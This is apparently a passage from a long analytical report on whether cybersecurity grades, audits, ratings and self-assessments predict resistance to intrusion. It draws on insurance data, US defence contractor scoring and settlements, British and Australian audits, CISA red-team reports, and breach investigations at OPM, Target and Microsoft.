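Insurers ask applicants which controls they have, and can later compare the answers with claims. Marsh McLennan made this comparison for its clients in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023). The strongest association was with hardening, which means switching off unneeded functions and replacing unsafe default settings. Clients that reported it were more than five times less likely to have an incident. The association was weaker for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at log-in. Even clients that used it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data were only 1.4 times less likely to have an incident.

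Multi-factor authentication may matter more than these results indicate, because many insurers will not cover an applicant without it, which leaves few policyholders without it for comparison. Hardening is less common and takes continuous work, so an organisation that does it is probably well run in other ways too, and those other practices may explain part of the fivefold difference.

The answers are also self-assessments by people who want insurance. Suppose half of all applicants have a control that cuts their yearly risk from 4% to 2%, and 30% of those without it claim to have it. The group that answers yes then has a risk of about 2.5%, so applicants who answer no appear to have 1.6 times the risk of those who answer yes, rather than twice the risk. Undetected false answers therefore tend to make a useful control look less effective than it is, unless the applicants who give them differ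 in other ways.

SecurityScorecard argues that an insurance questionnaire is too static for a risk that changes constantly, and that ratings can fill in missing or incomplete answers. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but it has a point, because a rating does not depend on the applicant's honesty. An insurer has good reason to use both, since the questionnaire covers things that no outside scan can detect, such as whether the organisation tests its backups.

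### Audits of listed companies, and security products in hospitals

Listed companies in the United States are a rare case in which a self-assessment can be compared with an audit of the same subject. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers report on their internal controls over financial reporting (section 302), and at most larger companies an outside auditor also examines those controls (section 404). *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* linked these reports for 3,398 companies to 213 breaches at 184 of them between 2005 and 2015.

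In its model, an adverse audit opinion is associated with about 8.5% more breaches, and a management report that controls are effective is associated with 2.9% fewer. The audit is about three times as informative as the self-assessment, but both effects are very small. The data imply that about 0.6% of companies have a recorded breach each year, and the rate would still be below 0.7% among those with an adverse opinion.

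The results vary widely by type of breach. Auditors had given adverse opinions in every case of card fraud, but there were at most 12 of these. They had called the controls effective in 88% of cases that involved a portable device, such as a lost laptop. They were also poor at identifying the weaknesses behind hacking and malware. The auditors are not really to blame, because these audits exist to catch errors in financial statements. By 2009 only about 2% of opinions were adverse, so an investor using them to look for vulnerable companies would have had few warnings.

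A list of installed security controls can mislead. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues combined data on more than 5,000 US hospitals with 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They expected hospitals with more security technology to have fewer breaches, but did not find a direct effect. The technology seemed to help more at hospitals that had made it part of their routines (substantive adoption) than at those that had it mainly for appearances (symbolic adoption).

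If that is right, a grade based on which products an organisation owns will be a poor guide, and an assessor has to find out how people use them. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because nobody observed the hospitals at work. A statistical model sorted them into two classes by their patterns of breaches and by characteristics such as size, age and ownership, and the researchers interpreted one class as symbolic adopters. The hospitals in that class may instead differ from the rest in some other way.

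### How much size, sector and selection explain

Only one of the ratings studies both controls for company size and sector and tests its model on companies that weren't used to build it.

| Study | Worst against best grade | Interested party | Grade taken before the breach? | Allowance for size and sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sohval (2024) | 13.8 times | SecurityScorecard | Recalculated later; window can overlap with the intrusion | Matched on internet addresses |
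| Sohval (2022) | 7.7 times | SecurityScorecard | Recalculated later; window can overlap with the intrusion | Sampled by internet addresses |
| Bitsight | 5 times | Bitsight | Not stated | Not stated |
| Marsh McLennan | 4.8 times | Bitsight supplied the ratings | Yes, at the start of the year | None described |
| IHS Markit | Varies by region | Bitsight's partner | Yes, the month before | Industry median |
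| Hu and colleagues | Not reported | Bitsight supplied the data | Apparently | Headcount and sector |

Company size could account for a good part of the 4.8, because large companies have more incidents and lower Bitsight ratings. In developed Europe, IHS Markit found an average rating of 605 for companies worth more than $5 billion and 667 for those worth less than $1 billion. Suppose half the companies in the worst band and a tenth of those in the best have revenues above $1 billion, and the rest have revenues below $100 million. At the incident rates from the other claims study, 9.9% for the large companies and 1.6% for the small ones, the worst band would have 2.4 times the risk of the best even if the ratings contained no information about security.

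Sector matters somewhat less. In the same claims study, incident rates ranged from 2.2% in real estate to 6.1% in education. The insurance data probably also understate any relationship between ratings and incidents, because insurers turn away some of the worst applicants, which leaves fewer badly protected companies in the sample.

When Hu and colleagues added Bitsight's ratings to a model based on headcount and sector, its C-statistic on held-out companies rose from 76.5% to 77.8%. Information about each company's suppliers raised it to 78.8%. The gain from the ratings is statistically significant but looks negligible. With the ratings, the model correctly ranks 13 more of every 1,000 pairs of one breached and one unbreached company.

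That impression is partly an effect of the measure, because a score that is already high is hard to raise. If the ratings and the other predictors were independent and roughly normally distributed, a gain of this size would require a rating that scored about 0.60 on its own. The tenth of companies with the worst ratings would then have about 3.5 times the breach risk of the tenth with the best, after allowing for size and sector. An impressive ratio in an advertisement can therefore describe the same modest amount of information as a seemingly trivial gain in an academic table. The true figure may be a little higher, since any predictive information the ratings share with headcount was credited to headcount.

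In most of the studies that break the ratings down, poor upkeep is also a warning sign. Outdated browsers and operating systems are among the top warning signs in Sohval's breach data and in both sets of insurance claims. In Hammouchi and colleagues' data, the best technical predictors were open ports and expired certificates. An attacker who scans the whole internet for easy targets can see these signs as well as a ratings company can.

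The evidence is much weaker for attackers who choose their target first. In the largest of Liu and colleagues' three incident sources, only 16 of roughly 700 incidents are labeled cyber-espionage, and people who steal secrets for a government try hard to stay out of such databases and avoid prompting insurance claims.

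## Independent re-checks and authorised intrusion tests

With an organisation's permission, outsiders can check its grade without waiting for a breach. A second assessor can examine the organisation against the same requirements to see whether the grade was accurate. A red team can also try to break in, which tests whether an organisation with a good grade can keep intruders out.

### How US defence contractors score themselves

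The US Defense Department requires contractors that hold its sensitive but unclassified information to meet the 110 security requirements of the NIST standard SP 800-171. *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology, Version 1.2.1* (2020) explains how the department scores compliance. A contractor starts at 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how much harm the gap could do.

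| Points lost | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Limit access to authorised users |
| 3 | 14 | Encrypt sensitive data on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | Don't reuse user identifiers for a set period |
| No score possible | 1 | Have a written security plan |

A contractor with a security plan and nothing else would lose 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 = 313 points and score -203, the bottom of the scale. (Two of the 44, multi-factor authentication and encryption, cost only 3 points if the contractor has them partly in place.)

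The weights make the score more informative than a simple count, but a contractor can still score well with a critical failure. The department says that failing to limit access to authorised users makes all the other access controls ineffective and allows "easy exploitation of the network". Yet a contractor with only this gap scores 105, one point more than a contractor that misses six minor requirements.

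Assessors can also disagree in good faith. Most requirements are all or nothing, so a safeguard counts as missing even if it covers three quarters of what it should. But an assessor may count a requirement as met despite a "temporary deficiency", such as a few machines that need replacing, if the contractor has a plan to fix it. There is no standard limit on how long one may last. If a contractor has five such deficiencies, each in a different 5-point requirement, a lenient assessor would give it 110 and a strict one 85.

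The department assigns only "low" confidence to a self-assessment. It assigns "medium" confidence if trained officials have reviewed the contractor's security plan, and "high" if they have also checked evidence that the safeguards exist, for example by watching a demonstration of multi-factor authentication. Even for the high level, assessors don't need access to the contractor's network.

### Scores that outsiders contradicted

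In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was actually -142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena about its cybersecurity. The company admitted this in a March 2025 settlement and agreed to pay $4.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

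By claiming a score of 104, the company reported losing only 6 points, but a score of -142 means it had lost 252 of a possible 313. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) adds that the outside audit found 78% of the required measures missing. The two scores are 18 months apart, so changes during that time could explain part of the gap, but the company would have had to dismantle most of its defences to fall that far. Differences of judgement can't explain the gap either, since even disputes over every 5-point requirement would account for only 220 of the 246 points.

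*For Better or MORSE* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls this the first settlement under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, to rest on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outsider gave it a lower one. The case is unusually well documented because the company itself had commissioned the evidence used against it.

In December 2020 Georgia Tech and its research corporation reported a score of 98 that supposedly applied to the whole campus. The government alleged that the campus had no single computer system that such a score could describe, and that the 98 was for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment. It also alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research for the military had failed to install, update or run antivirus tools until December 2021. The corporation paid $875,000 to settle the case, with no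 finding of liability, according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. If the allegations are right, someone could have repeated every calculation behind the 98 without finding an error, because the mistake was in what the score described.

On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that two more contractors, the related aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million over allegations that included inaccurate assessments (Legal 500, *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*, 2026). Neither this settlement nor MORSECORP's identifies a breach. The settlements are evidence that self-scores can be badly wrong, but they do not show whether an accurate score predicts intrusions.

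### How large is the average error?

We can't infer from settlements how common overstated scores are, because prosecutors hear mostly about the worst cases. Former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team brought the case against the university, and a whistleblower received $851,000 from the MORSECORP settlement. Suppose 2% of 10,000 contractors overstate their scores by more than 200 points. Prosecutors would then have 200 such cases to choose from, and the few they settled each year would look just as bad as if half of all contractors overstated their scores that much.

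The government's own re-checks cover a selected group too. According to a filing on OMB.report, a site that collects federal paperwork, the department may choose contractors for a medium or high assessment based on how critical their programmes are. Firms with critical programmes may have better security than most, or more complicated systems that are harder to secure, so it isn't clear which way this biases the results.

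There seems to be no official count of how often government assessors lower a self-score. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, a presentation by Henderson and Spence (2022), lists the ten requirements that contractors most often fail to meet. Government-validated encryption comes first, but failing it is often less serious than it sounds, because a contractor that encrypts its data with an unvalidated product also fails. Multi-factor authentication comes second. Four of the other eight concern noticing or handling an intrusion. Three of those four are about keeping and reviewing activity logs, and one is about testing the response to an incident.

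Surveys give a rough idea of how much contractors trust their own scores. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned a survey of 302 contractors (MeriTalk, 2026).

| Year | Average self-score | Very or extremely confident that their score is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | -12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

The fall in confidence may mean that contractors are inflating their scores more than they used to, and know it. It could also be healthy, since a firm that has studied the requirements closely, or read about MORSECORP, has good reason to be less certain than it was in 2024. Only 67% of the 2026 sample had submitted a score.

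In the survey, 63% of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. The other 37% or so had presumably expected to pass, and nearly all of those assessed had used outside help to prepare. That 37% is probably the closest available figure to a rate of disagreement between contractors and assessors. But it doesn't show how large the errors were, and it comes from contractors' own accounts, in a survey whose sponsor benefits when contractors doubt themselves.

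### The pause in outside assessment

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was going to provide better data. Under it, the Defense Department planned to replace many self-scores with assessments by accredited private firms. The government centre where Henderson and Spence worked checks these firms and is the only assessor for the highest level, according to its parent agency, DCMA. The rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, uses the same subtraction method for a Level 2 self-assessment and a Level 2 certificate. Contractors moving from one to the other would therefore have produced thousands of pairs of comparable scores. These pairs would have understated the original errors somewhat, because contractors fix problems before an assessor arrives, but they would have covered far more than the worst cases.

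The first phase of the programme, which began in November 2025, relied mainly on self-assessment. Outside assessment was to become common in the second phase, from 10 November 2026. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended that phase and began a 60-day review. Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that self-assessments would continue without the planned third-party certificates. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), a companion memo instructed officials to remove the requirements for private and government certification from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. The department says it will rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" during the review.

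The pause has outlasted the 60 days. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a memo of 3 September confirmed the pause and that a reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October. The second phase was still on hold when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. So the government still requires most contractors to have the kind of score in which it has low confidence.

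The main argument for the pause is cost. The department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If the two groups are otherwise similar, about two thirds of the larger sum goes to meeting and documenting the requirements, which the pause leaves in force. The remaining third is still a lot of money for a small firm. One witness, who runs a company of five people, had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs. He wanted the Pentagon to mark more clearly which information needs protection, so that fewer companies would have to meet the standard, but he did not want the standard lowered.

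The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wants the programme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Her concern is reasonable, because a contractor's systems can change a great deal between assessments that may be three years apart. Returning to self-assessments would not address this problem, because they also cover only a single point in time.

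Many contractors are continuing despite the pause. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that does such assessments, 78.2% of respondents already had a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor or were continuing towards one, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Only 23.3% of prime contractors were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. The contractors that continued either volunteered or had customers who insisted, so comparing their breaches with other contractors' will raise the same selection problem as with Cyber Essentials.

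### Re-checks in Britain and Australia

The British government estimated that 25% of government organisations met its minimum standards in 2022. Its spending watchdog later called the data behind that estimate "limited and subjective", in a passage quoted by NIK, Poland's audit office. From April 2023, independent reviewers verified what departments reported, under a scheme called GovAssure. Instead of applying one common standard, the government also agreed targets with each department based on its role and how likely it was to attract attackers. This brings the assessment closer to a claim about resistance to particular attackers.

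By August 2024 the reviewers had assessed 58 critical systems and found significant gaps. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports low maturity in several basic controls, including keeping track of equipment, monitoring systems and planning the response to an incident. The last two concern detecting and handling intruders, as do several items on the American list.

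The British results don't give an average error for self-assessment either. The 25% is a share of organisations, while the 58 are individual systems, which the government selected because they matter most. The scheme has also left much out. Departments had at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems in March 2024, and the watchdog found that the government did not know how vulnerable they were.

Australian auditors have compared self-reported and verified maturity more directly. In *Compliance with the NSW Cyber Security Policy* (2021), the Audit Office of New South Wales examined nine state agencies that had rated their own maturity against 20 mandatory requirements. All nine had overstated their maturity on at least one requirement. Seven could not provide evidence for their ratings on the Essential Eight, a national list of basic defences.

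It is less worrying than it sounds that all nine agencies overstated at least one requirement. If an agency had a 10% chance of overstating each of the 20 requirements, it would have an 88% chance of overstating at least one (1 - 0.9²⁰), and all nine agencies would do so almost a third of the time. The missing evidence is more worrying, because an agency that can't show how it arrived at a rating probably did not check very carefully.

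Australia's national audit office found something similar in *Cyber Security Strategies of Non-Corporate Commonwealth Entities* (2021). Three of the bodies it examined had reported fully implementing at least one of four essential defences, and two of them, the Attorney-General's Department and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, were wrong. The sample is tiny, but the Attorney-General's Department was responsible for the government's protective security policy.

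The errors in these audits run mostly in one direction. Careless but unbiased organisations would sometimes underrate themselves, so the pattern suggests optimism or incentives as well as carelessness. (Auditors may also look harder for overstatement, which is what they are there to find.)

### Authorised break-ins

In 2022 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, attacked a large critical-infrastructure organisation at the organisation's request. *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (2023) describes the target as having a mature cyber posture. The organisation commissioned regular intrusion tests and used the findings to strengthen its network. CISA's team still got in, kept its access and moved between sites in different parts of the country. The organisation did not notice, even when the team tried to set off a response.

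The team did not fully reach its goal of entering the organisation's most sensitive business systems. Multi-factor authentication kept it out of one, and it had a workable plan for another but ran out of time. A single grade of "mature" does not show that multi-factor authentication worked where it mattered most while the monitoring failed completely.

*CISA Red Team's Operations Against a Federal Civilian Executive Branch Organization* (2024) describes CISA's next published test, which targeted a civilian federal agency. The test began in early 2023 without notice to the agency's defenders and imitated a long operation by a hostile state. The team took over the agency's main network, then reached other organisations that the agency's systems trusted. The defenders did not uncover the operation for about five months, after which the team began working with them openly. Early on, the team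 had told its contacts at the agency about an unpatched server, and the agency took more than two weeks to install the update.

This agency is one of those that inspectors general rate every year, so a rating for it almost certainly exists. But CISA did not name the agency, so nobody outside the government can compare its rating with the result of the intrusion test. Secrecy makes sense while the weaknesses remain, but the comparison would still be useful several years later.

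In a third test, which CISA published in November 2024, the team took about three months to gain control of another critical-infrastructure organisation's network and several of its sensitive business systems. It first got in through access left behind by another company's security assessment. The defenders found signs of this early activity but were slow to act on them. They had the information they needed to stop the attack, so an audit that checked only whether the organisation collects such information would have given it credit.

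The Interior Department's inspector general has run narrower tests. In *P@s$w0rds at the U.S. Department of the Interior* (2023), inspectors tried to recover the department's passwords from their scrambled stored form, using equipment that cost less than $15,000. They recovered 16% within 90 minutes and eventually 21% (18,174 of 85,944). These included the passwords of 288 accounts with elevated privileges and 362 accounts of senior officials. The most common password, "Password-1234", was used on 478 active accounts and met the department's rules.

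A year later the same office reported testing whether the department would notice someone taking sensitive data from one of its cloud systems. The inspectors placed fake personal records there and tried more than 100 times in a week to remove them. The department did not detect or stop any of the attempts.

| Test | Starting point and time | Goal reached? | Did defenders notice? | Grade or description at the time |
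|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, infrastructure organisation, 2022 | Outside | Partly | No | "Mature", in CISA's words |
| CISA, federal agency, 2023 | Outside; about five months in secret | Yes | No | Unknown, because the agency is unnamed |
| CISA, infrastructure organisation, published 2024 | Outside; about three months | Yes | Partly, but acted slowly | None published |
| Interior passwords, published 2023 | Held the stored passwords; 90 minutes for most results | 21% of passwords | Not tested | Not effective, fiscal 2021 |
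| Interior cloud data, published 2024 | Inside the cloud system; one week | Yes | No | Not effective, fiscal 2021 |

Interior's results agree with its grades, which included the inspectors' verdict and last place on the White House's public metrics a month before the password report came out. The mature infrastructure organisation is the only real mismatch in the table, and "mature" was the testers' impression rather than a formal grade. Five tests of four organisations are far too few to show whether better-graded organisations resist attack better.

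### What a test adds to an audit

An auditor examines one by one the controls that an attacker faces together. An organisation can have good monitoring software, trained staff and a written response plan, and still fail to act because nobody connects one warning with another. CISA's tests measured how well monitoring, staff and response plans worked together. They also covered routes that no list of requirements would mention, such as the access that an earlier assessor forgot to remove.

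The password test exposed a different kind of gap: the department's password rules were too weak. An auditor who checked whether the department had rules and enforced them could have found no problem. It took an attempt to recover the passwords to show how weak the rules were.

Organisations often object that such tests are unfair. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2018) describes a two-person team that took one hour to gain access to a weapon system and one day to gain full control. Defence officials told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and discounted some test results as unrealistic. Such objections may be valid for particular tests. At Interior, for example, the inspectors started with data that a real intruder would first have had to steal.

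But a test that starts inside can still be informative if readers treat its result as conditional on the attacker having already got in. Suppose 5% of attackers get as far as the stored passwords, and half of those can then reach something valuable. An attacker from outside has a 2.5% chance of success, but a test that starts inside measures only the 50%. An organisation needs to know both the 5% and the 50%, since lowering either reduces the risk.

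Some testers also estimate how sophisticated an attacker would have to be to get in. The health department's inspector general has done this in its tests of state Medicaid systems, which handle health coverage for people on low incomes. Such an estimate is close to a grade for intrusion resistance, although it depends on the testers' judgement.

An intrusion test covers only the systems that the contract allows, and testers avoid anything that could damage the organisation's operations. The result also reflects one team's work in one period. A few weeks later, testers might have broken into the second sensitive system at CISA's first target, or the target might have installed an update that closed the route.

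CISA also publishes these reports to share lessons, and a team that failed to break in would have fewer to share. Three successful break-ins in three reports therefore don't show that red teams always succeed.

If red teams nearly always break in, their results do little to distinguish good defences from bad ones. Suppose a red team breaks into 95% of badly defended organisations and 85% of well-defended ones. A successful break-in is then weak evidence of bad defences, since it is only 1.12 times as likely at a badly defended organisation (0.95 / 0.85). A failed attempt is stronger evidence of good defences, since it is three times as likely at a well-defended organisation (0.15 / 0.05), but it rarely happens.

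Testers could learn more from each attempt by recording how long they took to reach the goal, how long they went unnoticed and which control stopped them, if any did. An organisation that catches intruders on the second day is much better protected than one that never catches them, but a yes-or-no result would rate the two the same if testers got into both.

The US government may already have enough tests for a comparison with grades. Researchers would need about 140 tests in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 95% and 85%, and GAO counted 318 systems for fiscal 2022 alone. In practice they would need more tests, because systems at the same agency share staff and defences, and the exercises probably varied a lot in length and difficulty. Still, an office with access to the results could match them with the inspectors' ratings from the year before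 and publish the totals for each rating without naming agencies.

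## What breach investigations show about earlier grades

After a serious breach, investigators usually try to work out how the intruders got in, and anyone can then compare that route with what earlier assessors examined. The comparison is most useful when the assessors published detailed findings as well as a score, as they did for years at the US Office of Personnel Management.

### An average score and a severe warning

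The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees and, in 2015, also handled background checks for security clearances. That year it disclosed the theft of personnel records on 4.2 million current and former employees and background-check data on 21.5 million people. OPM had already discovered an intrusion in March 2014, according to *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff. OPM's director told Congress that the intruders had used a contractor's stolen log-in details.

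OPM's inspector general had evaluated the agency every year. The scores below come from OMB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2015). The written findings come from *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015), testimony by the official in charge of the inspector general's audits.

| Fiscal year | OPM's score | Average of the large agencies scored | Finding on security management | Finding on system authorisations |
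|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 77% | 76% | Material weakness | No longer a concern |
| 2013 | 83% | 76% | Material weakness | None |
| 2014 | 74% | 76% | Significant deficiency | Material weakness |

In fiscal 2013, the last full year before OPM discovered the first intrusion, its score tied for tenth among 23 agencies. The score alone suggested that OPM was slightly better than average. Yet its inspectors reported a "material weakness", which Esser defines as a deficiency severe enough to prevent an organisation from adequately protecting its data. They had reported one in OPM's security management every year since 2007.

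At the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), each office had long run its own systems, often under security officers who had no security background and also held another full-time job. OPM's score did not reflect this weakness, partly because the federal metrics did not directly cover how an agency manages security.

The yes-or-no format of the metrics also hid how serious weaknesses were. Inspectors answered 104 questions, mostly about whether parts of a security programme existed. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) answered yes to whether OPM tracks, prioritises and repairs weaknesses, but noted two questions later that 38 of OPM's 47 main systems had repairs more than 120 days overdue. If every question counted equally, a "no" would lower the score by less than one point out of 100, however dangerous the gap.

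The written findings for 2014 were much closer to what went wrong. Eleven of the 47 systems were running without a valid authorisation, the approval that should follow a full security assessment. Two of the eleven supported over 65% of the systems that OPM operated itself, and two others belonged to the office responsible for background investigations. None of the 47 required users to log in with an identity card, which would have made a stolen password much less useful. The inspectors recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but OPM shut down none of them. (The inspector general's office was itself co-owner of one.)

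A missing authorisation means only that nobody has completed the assessment that might find a way in. But OPM's managers could see from the audit which systems to worry about, which they could not see from a score of 74%.

### How much the warnings could have predicted

The written findings therefore gave a better picture than the score of where OPM was weak, but they were less useful for predicting whether it would suffer a breach. The 2014 audit contained 29 recommendations, and Esser concentrated on three areas when he testified seven months later. By then the thefts were widely known, which made it easier to pick out the important warnings.

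GAO's *Federal Information Security* (2015) found that the inspectors general of all 24 large agencies had reported weaknesses in how their agencies carried out the law's requirements, so the existence of such warnings did not distinguish OPM from the others. The scores would have been no better, since anyone using them to predict where the next big theft would happen would have started with the housing department, which scored 19%.

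Official documents were hard to reconcile even on the control that mattered most. The inspectors found that by September 2014 over 95% of OPM's workstations required a card to reach the network, and they reported that remote access required a second proof of identity. OMB listed OPM among 16 agencies where most ordinary users could log in with just a password. These statements may describe different accounts or different months, but a reader could not tell from them whether a stolen password would be enough to get into OPM's network.

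The House committee's staff report blamed OPM's leaders. It calls the failure to keep authorisations current and use strong multi-factor authentication "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", as quoted by CyberScoop. According to SecurityWeek, it alleges that OPM's leaders ignored advice from their own head of security operations to install a detection product after the March 2014 discovery. They installed it only in April 2015, when it consistently found threats. *The final word on the OPM breach?* (Robinson, 2016) notes that the committee's Democrats rejected at least parts of the report. The audits support the claim that OPM had received years of warnings, but they also credit it with real improvements in 2014, including a security centre staffed around the clock. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned in July 2015.

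### A certificate for part of a network

At Target, a large American retailer, a good grade came shortly before the breach. An outside assessor certified in September 2013 that the company met the payment-card standard. Mulligan (2014), in *Testimony of John Mulligan*, who was Target's chief financial officer, says that this meant meeting about 300 requirements. Intruders got in on 12 November. They stole data on about 40 million payment cards and personal details of up to 70 million customers, and Target learned of the theft only when the Justice Department contacted it a month later. (At least 12 million people were in both groups, so the total was at most 98 million, somewhat below the 110 million in some accounts.)

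The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the intruders' route from press reports and expert analyses, because Target had not yet finished its own investigation. The intruders apparently began by sending infected emails to a refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. The contractor reportedly relied on a free anti-malware program without real-time protection. The intruders used the contractor's log-in details to enter the outer part of Target's network. From there they reached the cash registers and installed software that copied card data before Target's system encrypted it.

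Target told investors that the assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant. The contractor's billing system was not part of the payment system. The standard required a second proof of identity for remote access to payment networks, but a former manager said Target rarely asked its smaller contractors for one. The certificate could still have been accurate about everything it covered.

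An assessor can safely exclude part of a network only if nobody can get from there to the rest. Target's intruders crossed over, so the separation had failed. It is unclear whether the assessor misjudged it in September or Target weakened it afterwards. The intruders may also have used a default account that came with a management program, and the standard tells companies to change or remove unneeded default accounts. If they did, the certificate probably covered this weakness, and either the assessor overlooked it or it appeared later.

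Target also had warnings during the attack. Its detection software reportedly raised urgent alerts when the intruders installed programs to send out the stolen data, and could have deleted those programs automatically if the security team had allowed it to. Mulligan confirms that staff evaluated some signs of the intrusion at the time. He adds that Target's systems logged more than a billion events on an average day, from which software selected a few hundred for staff to review.

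The theory of mass attacks suggests that a certificate should protect best against ordinary criminals with ordinary tools. Experts disagreed about whether the card-copying software used in this attack was ordinary. A director at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated", while a Homeland Security official called it "incredibly sophisticated". Versions of it sold for around $2,000. Getting in through a contractor took more planning, so the attack probably falls somewhere between a mass attack and a patient government operation.

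After the breach, Target divided its network more strictly, restricted which programs could run on its registers, and required a second proof of identity for more kinds of access. These repairs closely match the route the intruders took. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* puts the breach costs Target had reported by then at $248 million.

Digital Transactions reported in 2014 that a growing number of retailers and payment processors besides Target had suffered a breach less than a year after passing their annual inspection. Companies have to pass every year to stay certified, so any certified company that suffers a breach will have passed within the previous year, however good or bad the standard is.

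### Weaknesses that belong to a supplier

A customer often can't inspect a supplier's systems and has to rely on someone else's assessment. US agencies do this for cloud services through FedRAMP, which began in 2011. OMB describes it as a replacement for the varied and duplicative assessments that agencies used to make separately. A cloud company goes through one assessment against a common set of controls, and many agencies can then use the result. This saves a lot of work, and one careful assessment is probably better than many hurried ones. But if the assessment misses something, that mistake affects every agency that relies on it.

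The 2023 theft of government email from Microsoft's cloud shows how little an agency's own grade can reveal about a weakness in a supplier's systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that studied major incidents, reported in 2024 that hackers linked to China had forged log-in tokens with a Microsoft signing key from 2016. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it also open the accounts of organisations, including the State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

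An inspector at the State Department could have examined every computer in the building without learning of the key. An assessor of Microsoft's government service might also have missed it, because it belonged to the company's consumer business. As at Target, the attackers started from something that seemed barely related to what they wanted.

The State Department noticed the theft using detailed activity logs that Microsoft sold as part of a more expensive licence. The year before, the department's inspector general had rated its security programme not effective. A poor overall grade can evidently hide a strength as well as a weakness. Microsoft later gave more customers access to such logs at no extra cost.

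The OPM case also involved one organisation looking after another's data. The stolen personnel records were in a shared data centre at the Interior Department, which scored 92% for fiscal 2014, well above OPM's 74%. The theft does not prove that Interior's score was wrong, because intruders who control one agency's network can sometimes reach another through a connection that both trust, as CISA's red team did in 2023. But Interior's score might have reassured OPM's employees, whose records were stolen anyway.

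### A dispute about the audit reports themselves

In all these cases, assessors seem to have done an assessment, whatever its limits. A more basic worry is that a company can buy a report based on little or no assessment. In March 2026 the anonymous author deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the American company Delve, which helps others prepare for audits, of faking compliance. Delve's customers wanted certificates such as ISO 27001, or SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accountant describes and tests how a service company protects its customers' data.

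The author alleges that Delve faked evidence and wrote conclusions that audit firms then approved without proper checks. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the claims and says its customers' reports are similar because they use standard industry templates. Inc. also reports that several customers, including the software company Lovable, announced they were moving to competitors. These departures show that customers were worried, but they are not evidence that the accusations are true. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also treats the accusations as unproven.

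Delve's explanation could account for much of the similar wording. Two companies that use the same cloud service and follow the same standard may well describe their controls in the same words. Auditors also borrow wording from the criteria they apply, as the evaluators of the Gulf Coast council did. A template can't explain identical test results as easily, because auditors who looked at real records would normally have examined different dates, samples and employees at each company, and would sometimes have found exceptions. An investigator could therefore learn more from the auditors' working papers than from comparing the text of the reports.

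IANS, a security research firm, points out that if certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the legal risk. A customer comparing two suppliers would have trouble spotting the problem, since a report based on invented evidence can look as thorough as an honest one. The dispute is about whether some reports contain any information. It doesn't involve a known breach, so it doesn't show whether good SOC 2 reports predict resistance to intrusion.

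### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Investigators rarely study organisations that were not breached, whether their grades were good or bad. Without those cases for comparison, the number of breached organisations with good grades is very weak evidence of whether grades predict resistance to intrusion.

Suppose investigators study ten breaches and find that four of the victims had passed an audit. One would expect this result from the grade in the worked example at the start, where organisations that fail have three times the risk of those that pass, but also from a worthless grade that passes 40% of organisations at random. To tell the two grades apart, the investigators would need to know what share of organisations without a breach had passed, which would be 70% in the worked example and 40% with the worthless grade.

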